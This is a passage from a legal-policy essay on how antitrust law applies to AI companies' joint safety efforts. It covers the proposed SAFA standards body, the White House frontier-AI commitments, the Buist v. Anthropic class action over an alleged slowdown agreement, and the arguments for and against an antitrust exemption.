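The Nasdaq scandal is evidence against that last argument, because the dealers were rivals who all profited from wide spreads. AI companies could similarly share an interest in easy tests that let all of them release models sooner. Rivalry among members protects against rules that favor one company, but the SRO would have to rely on its independent directors and the agency to prevent rules that are too lenient on all of them.

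The Washington Examiner column also proposes that any mandatory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renews it. Congress could then let a captured SRO lapse. If Congress renewed the scheme, the SRO could cite the renewal in court, much as Blackmun in *Gordon* relied on Congress's later approval of the SEC's role.

Others fear that large developers will write rules that smaller ones cannot meet. Axios expects start-ups and open-source developers to face "a much steeper climb" because they lack the big companies' lawyers and security teams. Thomas answers that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of compliance will not keep anyone out. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. These are good answers about cost, but they would not help the company in the example. It could afford the test but might not survive an unexplained refusal,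 so it needs a fast appeal more than an exemption.

Open-weight models need different treatment because their developers may have no reason to cooperate with an SRO. Under Thomas's plan, the agency would keep a registry of approved models, tested at public expense. A company offering one to customers would have to certify that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. These companies would have no part in running the SRO, while Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board. Thomas's approach gives open-source interests less influence but carries less antitrust risk, because a public agency would decide which open-weight models companies could offer. Under Hassabis's plan, a private board that includes competitors would make that decision, even with a few open-source directors.

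FINRA may also be a poor model for AI. Its examiners apply established rules to a familiar business, but an AI SRO would have to invent many of its tests. The AI SRO's findings could also be valuable to foreign spies, a problem that Nguyen and colleagues say FINRA has never had. The Cato Institute commentary predicts that an AI SRO would gradually come under the same government control as the securities SROs, losing the speed that was supposed to justify it. The commentary instead recommends several smaller bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and one for biological risks, each under an agency that knows the subject. Under this proposal, a federal agency would either make any decision to block a model or promptly review the decision before it took effect.

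Thomas replies that Congress has used SROs well beyond finance, in fields where technology moved too fast for federal agencies. That shows SROs can adapt to different fields, but not that they suit secret tests of dangerous capabilities. The Cato plan reduces the antitrust risk by giving the most coercive decisions to public officials. However, a general-purpose model might need approval from several bodies, each with its own rules and need for immunity. The agencies would know more about biology or computer security than a new AI regulator, but they would have no more experience deciding which models companies may sell.

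Competing private regulators are another alternative. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety standards and licenses private firms to check that developers meet them. Dean Ball's version is voluntary. Developers that join a certified private body receive a shield from liability, which they lose if the government decertifies the body. If one regulator refused a model, the developer could try another, so under *Northwest Stationers* a single refusal would be less likely to count as cutting off a competitor. But developers could also choose the most lenient regulator. Thomas thinks the government would have to run its own tests to check the licensed firms in Hadfield and Clark's plan, and that Ball's plan would need a minimum membership for each body. He argues that both plans would then look much like an SRO.

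## The AI companies' plan for a standards body without government oversight

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, without government oversight, rather than waiting for Congress to choose among these designs. It would largely avoid the constitutional objections to FINRA because it would not use government power. But it would also have no claim to implied immunity, so courts would judge its members' agreements under ordinary antitrust law.

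### How a federal plan became a private one

The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's July proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

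The companies originally wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when the draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved, according to 李's Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

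On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李, it would have four main functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
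- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models. Some members thought CAISI, the Commerce Department office that evaluates models, lacked the resources to do all the testing, but they had not settled how the two bodies would divide it. SAFA's membership was also undecided, and the companies had not said what SAFA could do to a developer that ignored its standards.

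Two of these details could matter in an antitrust case. First, SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Three companies might therefore write rules for competitors who had no part in drafting them. Second, a rejected competitor would surely point out that Paul Christiano, one candidate for scientific adviser, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI.

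At the end of September, SAFA was still a plan, and its target dates have not yet passed. The companies modeled it on FINRA, but it would have neither FINRA's statutory authority nor a supervisor like the SEC.

### The White House commitments

Six companies signed an accord with Trump on September 29, five days after The Information's report. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had both opposed the federal regulator, so they were evidently more comfortable with promises that each company would carry out itself.

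webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

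Reports of the event use two names, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the "Accord on Super Intelligence", almost certainly for the same document. Both names refer to voluntary commitments that the same six companies signed with Trump on the same day, and the internal controls, audits and board oversight that Mascellino lists for the accord match the four layers of the Joint Commitment. The signed text uses the first name, and the second seems to be the administration's label. The executive order that Trump issued that day is a separate document.

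*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of the deal as "police yourselves". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the deal in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but one that left other questions unanswered. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wanted Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

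### Why a pledge brings no immunity

The commitments cannot support implied immunity, because Congress did not create them. They also give no agency the power to approve a standard or reverse a decision, so there is no such power for an antitrust suit to interfere with. The signed text describes legislation as a future possibility: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

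Trump's signature does not change this. In the 1930s, major oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling, and later argued that federal officials had known about the program and approved it. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had provided a formal way to get approval and the companies had not used it. The White House's reported advice to settle standards within the industry would be no better a defense, although it might make the current Justice Department reluctant to sue.

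Most of the commitments do not need antitrust immunity, because a company can monitor its own models and hire its own auditor without agreeing on anything with a competitor. The exception is a promise to meet regularly and write updated safety standards and best practices. Such meetings are lawful in themselves, but the commitments would be no defense if the companies used one to agree on when to release their next models.

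### Which functions carry the most risk

No court has ruled on an AI standards body, so its antitrust risks have to be inferred from cases about other products.

Publishing tests is probably the safest thing SAFA could do. Developers could use or ignore the tests, and each would still decide alone when to release a model. A common format for incident reports would also carry little risk if the reports describe past failures. The risk would grow if developers used the reports to exchange prices or plans for unreleased products.

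Accrediting auditors is somewhat riskier, because an auditor that SAFA rejected could lose most of its potential customers if the largest developers hired only accredited firms. SAFA could reduce the risk by publishing its criteria, accepting every auditor that met them, and leaving developers free to hire unaccredited auditors.

An agreed delay carries much more antitrust risk. If the members promise not to release any model until 60 days after its testing begins, all their customers have to wait, and no member can win business by releasing sooner. If the tests really take 60 days, the members could argue that the delay is a necessary part of a useful joint project, and they would have a reasonable chance of avoiding the per se rule. An open-ended agreement to slow down research would be much harder to defend because there would be no such project for it to support.

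The companies could not save a slowdown agreement just by proving that slower development is safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because courts use the rule of reason to decide whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and a defendant may not argue that competition itself is bad for the public. The case for a slowdown agreement depends on a similar claim, that competition is making AI dangerous.

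Members would also take a serious risk if they agreed not to deal with uncertified developers. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas industry association refused its seal of approval to a manufacturer's burner, and gas companies in the association allegedly refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The manufacturer said that the association's tests were not objective and that competing manufacturers had influenced them. The Supreme Court held that these allegations were enough to claim a per se violation. Google sells computing services as well as AI models, so an agreement to deny those services to uncertified developers would look a lot like the gas companies' refusal.

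### A developer without a certificate

In a hypothetical case, a small company asks SAFA to certify an open-weight model that answers patients' questions for hospitals. SAFA refuses because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. A hospital group's insurer wants a certified model, so the group then cancels its $4 million contract with the company and buys a certified model from a SAFA member. The company sues SAFA and its members.

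If the insurer decided for itself to rely on SAFA's certificates, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, because nobody agreed to boycott the company. If SAFA's members had pressed insurers to demand certificates, the case would be closer to *Radiant Burners*.

Under the rule of reason, the company would first have to show harm to competition in the market, not just its own lost contract. The court would ask how many hospitals insist on a certificate and whether they would accept one from another body. If most buyers ignore SAFA, the company probably loses here, as Pacific Stationery risked doing when it could not show that its cooperative had market power. The company would have a much better case if SAFA had turned down every open-weight model and hospitals were now paying more for closed ones.

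SAFA would then have to justify the refusal. Under *Professional Engineers*, it would have a good argument if it focused on how certification improves competition. Hospitals cannot easily test an AI model themselves, so a reliable certificate helps them compare products. SAFA could not argue that hospitals should be denied the chance to buy an open-weight model because they might choose badly.

If SAFA offered a good justification, the company could still show that a less restrictive measure would have worked. SAFA might have published the model's test results with a warning about the safeguards, or certified it only for hospitals that run it on locked systems. The company would also want to know who made the decision and on what evidence. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival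 plastic product. They had technically followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court refused them the immunity that protects lobbying.

Under *Northwest Stationers*, SAFA would not break antitrust law merely by denying the company a hearing. But denying one would be unwise, because a written explanation from people with no stake in a rival model would be some of SAFA's best evidence.

### Buist v. Anthropic

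The first antitrust suit over cooperation on AI safety came before SAFA had written any standards. On September 18, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. They alleged that the companies had publicly agreed to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They also alleged that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

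The plaintiffs built their case from executives' public statements and press reports (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). In his September 12 essay, Amodei called for a slower pace and wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" an agreement to slow down.

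The plaintiffs do not need a signed contract to prove an agreement, and a public agreement can be as illegal as a secret one. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they may not have to. To avoid the rule that protects joint lobbying, they say they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They also point out that Congress has enacted no exemption and no agency ordered the companies to act, which makes an implied immunity defense very difficult.

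The plaintiffs' main problem is showing what the companies agreed to, because *Twombly* requires them to allege facts that make an illegal agreement plausible. Lehane's statement is their best evidence because it confirms joint work, but OpenAI described that work as an effort to create a standards body. Companies can write safety standards together without agreeing to build models more slowly. Altman's remark has a similar weakness. A company can refuse to wait for an exemption because it thinks its safety work is already legal. The claim against SpaceXAI looks weakest because OpenAI named only Anthropic and Google as its partners, although Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown.

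The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were breaking the law. That inference is weak, because companies that want to obey the law also have reason to ask for a waiver. A rule that treated such requests as evidence of guilt would discourage companies from making them.

Damages would also be hard to prove. Only six days passed between the essay and the suit, and even if an agreement began several weeks earlier, it had little time to make a subscription worse. The plaintiffs would have to estimate how good a chatbot would have been if its developer had worked faster. An injunction is a more realistic goal because the Clayton Act allows injunctions against threatened harm.

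On September 23, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. The plaintiffs could cite his statement as evidence that the companies are carrying out the alleged agreement, but OpenAI could answer that a company may lawfully slow its own work. News reports describe no filing after the complaint and no ruling. If a judge allows the case to proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal records of the SAFA talks, which might show much more clearly whether the companies ever discussed the pace of their work.

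### Officials' views on a waiver

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver. By October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration thought the companies were trying to protect themselves from competition.

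The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already criticized the idea on September 15. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, the regulations would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let the established companies stop competing with each other. Trump, who has called warnings about AI's dangers "hoaxes", seems unlikely to ask Congress for an exemption.

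Even a sympathetic administration could not grant what Amodei wanted, because only Congress can stop consumers like the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing.

### Protections short of immunity

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that AI developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of antitrust protection and oversight (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Four of the main routes are below.

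| Route | What it offers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The agency's view of a specific plan before it starts | Private plaintiffs can still sue, and the agency can change its mind |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for joint research | The rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages if the venture notifies the agencies | Most agreements that restrict how members market their own products |
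| The same act, for standards bodies (added in 2004) | The same protections for the body itself | The companies that take part in it |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defense for actions that carry out the agreement | Anything outside an agreement that the government has sponsored and approved |

The provisions for standards bodies seem to fit SAFA best, since they cover writing voluntary standards and checking whether products meet them. To qualify, a body needs an open process, a balance of interests, and a right of appeal. A body run by three developers would have trouble showing balance, so SAFA would probably need to bring in customers, smaller developers and open-weight companies. Even then, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could owe triple damages for their part in an unlawful restraint of trade.

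None of the first three routes would help much with an agreed slowdown. The Defense Production Act might, but it requires cooperation from an administration that has dismissed the idea. A review letter could be enough for publishing tests and accrediting auditors, because that conduct is probably lawful and the main obstacle is uncertainty.

When a business group asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection, most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in that kind of guidance from the agencies, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One contributor wanted the agencies to answer requests for letters promptly. Another thought letters were well suited to the problem but wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".

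### The case for an exemption and the case against it

Supporters of an exemption can argue, as Thomas does, that competition is making AI less safe. Antitrust law makes it very risky for companies to agree to slow down together, and under *Professional Engineers* a judge cannot excuse such an agreement on safety grounds. One of the Chamber's contributors, who opposed an exemption, made nearly the same point about the law. The contributor thought weighing safety against competition was beyond the agencies' expertise and would invite them to consider many other social goals. If courts and agencies should not weigh safety against competition, Congress is the obvious body to do it.

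Supporters can also cite *Buist*, a suit that a review letter would not have prevented. The prospect of triple damages may discourage companies from sharing even lawful safety information, much as the cost of litigation deterred the investment bankers in 1935.

Critics answer that the companies asking for protection are the ones that would profit from less competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said AI does need guardrails, and the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, as the steel conduit makers did.

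These suspicions do not show that Amodei or Altman is insincere, but even a sincere executive can write a standard that suits his own company. Under a broad exemption, a competitor harmed by that standard would have no antitrust claim.

The critics' strongest argument is that Congress could deal with the danger directly by requiring tests or limiting the pace of development. Companies could then comply without having to agree on anything with each other. Another of the Chamber's contributors recommended this approach, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the right incentives.

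An antitrust exemption would itself require legislation, so it is open to the usual objection that legislation takes too long. Amodei has warned that AI agents could become capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months, and an exemption would have to get through the same divided Congress as any other bill. It might pass sooner because it would be shorter and would not require lawmakers to decide what a safe pace is. The companies would then make that decision, which is a good reason to limit any exemption to agreements that a public agency has approved in advance.
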